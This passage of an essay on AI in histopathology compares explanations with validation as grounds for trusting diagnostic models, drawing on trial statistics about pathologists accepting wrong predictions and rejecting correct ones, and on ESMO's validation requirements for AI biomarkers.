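The model's prediction was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 AI-assisted readings, and the pathologists gave the same wrong diagnosis in 93 of them. Without AI, they had also been wrong in 81 of those 93 and right in the other 12. Guo and colleagues report these 12 as 0.2% of all AI-assisted readings. But the pathologists had been right without AI in at most 39 of the 120 readings, and they switched to the model's wrong diagnosis in at least 30% of those. This estimate is rough because every pathologist read every case, so the 120 readings come from only 15 cases.

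In this trial, rejecting correct advice led to more wrong diagnoses than accepting incorrect advice. The totals imply that the pathologists gave a wrong diagnosis in roughly 350 readings when the model was right, nearly four times the 93 in which they shared its mistake. With a model this accurate, an explanation that simply made pathologists more willing to agree would probably improve their diagnoses. The same explanation could do harm with the tumour cell model, which made substantial errors on about half the images.

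### Explanations for wrong predictions

Neither experiment isolates the effect of explanations. Rosbach and colleagues displayed prototypes and outlines of the detected cells alongside the AI's estimate, so explanations by example did not prevent the 38 harmful changes. But no group saw the estimate without these explanations, so the number might have been higher or lower without them. The lung trial's only comparison was between AI assistance and no assistance.

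*Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* reports the closest test of concepts on tissue, a small study in which most of the pathologists doubted the model's four mistakes. In one, the model answered "normal", but the pathologists saw tumour in some of the patches it selected. In another, it answered "tumour", but the patches showed normal stroma. However, the results do not include how often the pathologists doubted the model's correct answers, and no group saw the answers without the patches and concepts. A study that varied the concepts or similar cases while the model was wrong would be far more informative, but there seems to be little work of this kind on tissue.

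Research on other kinds of explanation gives little reason to assume that these would produce warranted trust. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested written explanations of AI advice. With the explanations, participants followed correct advice 74.6% of the time instead of 69.9%, a statistically significant increase. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time instead of 40.0%. That change was not significant, but the margin of error is wide enough to include a drop to about 32% or a rise to about 44%. According to the paper, this contrast does not show that explanations help people tell correct advice from wrong advice. A significant change and a nonsignificant one may not reliably differ from each other.

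*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they saw a biased model's predictions with explanations, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. Because the clinicians saw wrong predictions as well as explanations, the fall does not prove that the explanations did harm.

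### The case for relying on validation

If explanations don't reliably expose mistakes, a hospital might do better to demand stronger evidence that the model works. According to Innani and colleagues, Ghassemi and colleagues take this view and argue that current explanation methods often offer "false hope" for decisions about individual patients. Doctors can measure how often a model is right across thousands of cases, but a convincing explanation of one case may misrepresent how the model reached its answer or accompany a wrong one.

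Most of the pathologists King and colleagues interviewed did not object to black-box AI if someone had properly evaluated it, perhaps because they saw their own profession as a black box too. Some worried that insisting on explanations would limit what AI could do.

The European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) also puts validation first. For *ESMO basic requirements for AI-based biomarkers in oncology (EBAI)*, by Aldea, Salto-Tellez and colleagues, 37 experts voted over four rounds on what a model needs before doctors use it to measure or predict features of a cancer. The requirements they considered essential were a sound reference standard, good performance and evidence that the model works in other settings. ESMO Daily Reporter's *The first ESMO guidance for AI-based biomarkers* lists explainability, fairness, cost and turnaround time among the further aspects the experts recommend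 addressing.

The evidence they require depends on what the model does:

| Class | Task | Minimum validation |
|---|---|---|
| A | Measures an established marker, such as the share of cells that stain for HER2 | Comparison with the existing method |
| B | Estimates a known marker indirectly, such as a mutation from an H&E slide | Analytical validation |
| C1 | Uses a new pattern to predict the course of the disease | High-quality retrospective data |
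| C2 | Uses a new pattern to predict response to treatment | Prospective clinical trials as well, if the treatment is new |

The case for validation is strongest in class C. If a model has found a pattern that pathologists do not recognise, they cannot check it against their own knowledge, and a list of familiar concepts may leave out the part that matters. Tracking patients' outcomes is a better test.

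But a validation result depends on the cases used. Guo and colleagues propose letting biopsies skip a second pathologist's review when the model is very confident that they are malignant. In their study, 172 of 250 biopsies would have qualified, and all 172 were malignant, but zero errors in 172 cases is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.7%. The team also chose the confidence cut-off using the same biopsies, so the model may do worse on new ones.

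### The case for being able to check

Validation measures how often a model is wrong, but it cannot show whether the model is wrong about a particular biopsy, and the pathologist still has to sign the report. Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, argue that clinicians cannot justify or contest advice they do not understand, and that explanations can reveal when a model relies on an artefact or on habits specific to one hospital. An article in the trade magazine *The Pathologist* gives the example of a model that reports an 87% probability of cancer. To evaluate that figure, a pathologist needs to see which regions and features produced it and where the model is uncertain.

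This argument holds only if explanations look different when the model is wrong. Suppose a model is right about 90 of 100 biopsies, and its explanation seems doubtful to the pathologist for five of the ten wrong answers and nine of the 90 right ones. Among the 14 doubtful cases, 36% of the answers are wrong, compared with 6% of the other 86, so the pathologist knows where to spend extra time. If the explanations seem equally convincing for right and wrong answers, the risk of error stays at 10% in both groups, and reading them doesn't help the pathologist find the errors. Researchers could measure how much the explanations help by asking pathologists to judge them for a mixture of right and wrong answers.

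Innani and colleagues think explanations contribute strongly to trust, especially when a tool is new or the stakes are high, but do not consider them strictly necessary in every case. They suggest that models predicting response to treatment may need stronger explanations than models that outline cells. The ESMO experts instead ask for stronger trials as the stakes rise. A trial gives better evidence that a model predicting treatment response benefits patients, but explanations can help developers check before the trial whether the model has learned to recognise a hospital's stain.

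For simple measurements, pathologists can often check the output itself. If software outlines every cell it has counted, they can see whether it included the wrong ones. Interviews by King and colleagues suggest that trust is not a concern for such tasks. When a model screens patients for a mutation and only those it flags get a genetic test, the test can correct the model's false alarms but not its misses. Validation therefore has to establish how many patients with the mutation the model misses.

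Explanations are most useful when a hospital expects a pathologist to judge the model's answer, as with a suggested Gleason grade. Innani and colleagues describe how a pathologist could contest a grade by overriding it, recording the disagreement in the report and triggering a review. For the biopsy with crowded glands, a pathologist could do all this with only the model's grade of 3 + 4. But if the model also marks glands and labels them as fused, the pathologist knows which glands to look for in the next slice, and the reviewer knows what the disagreement is about.
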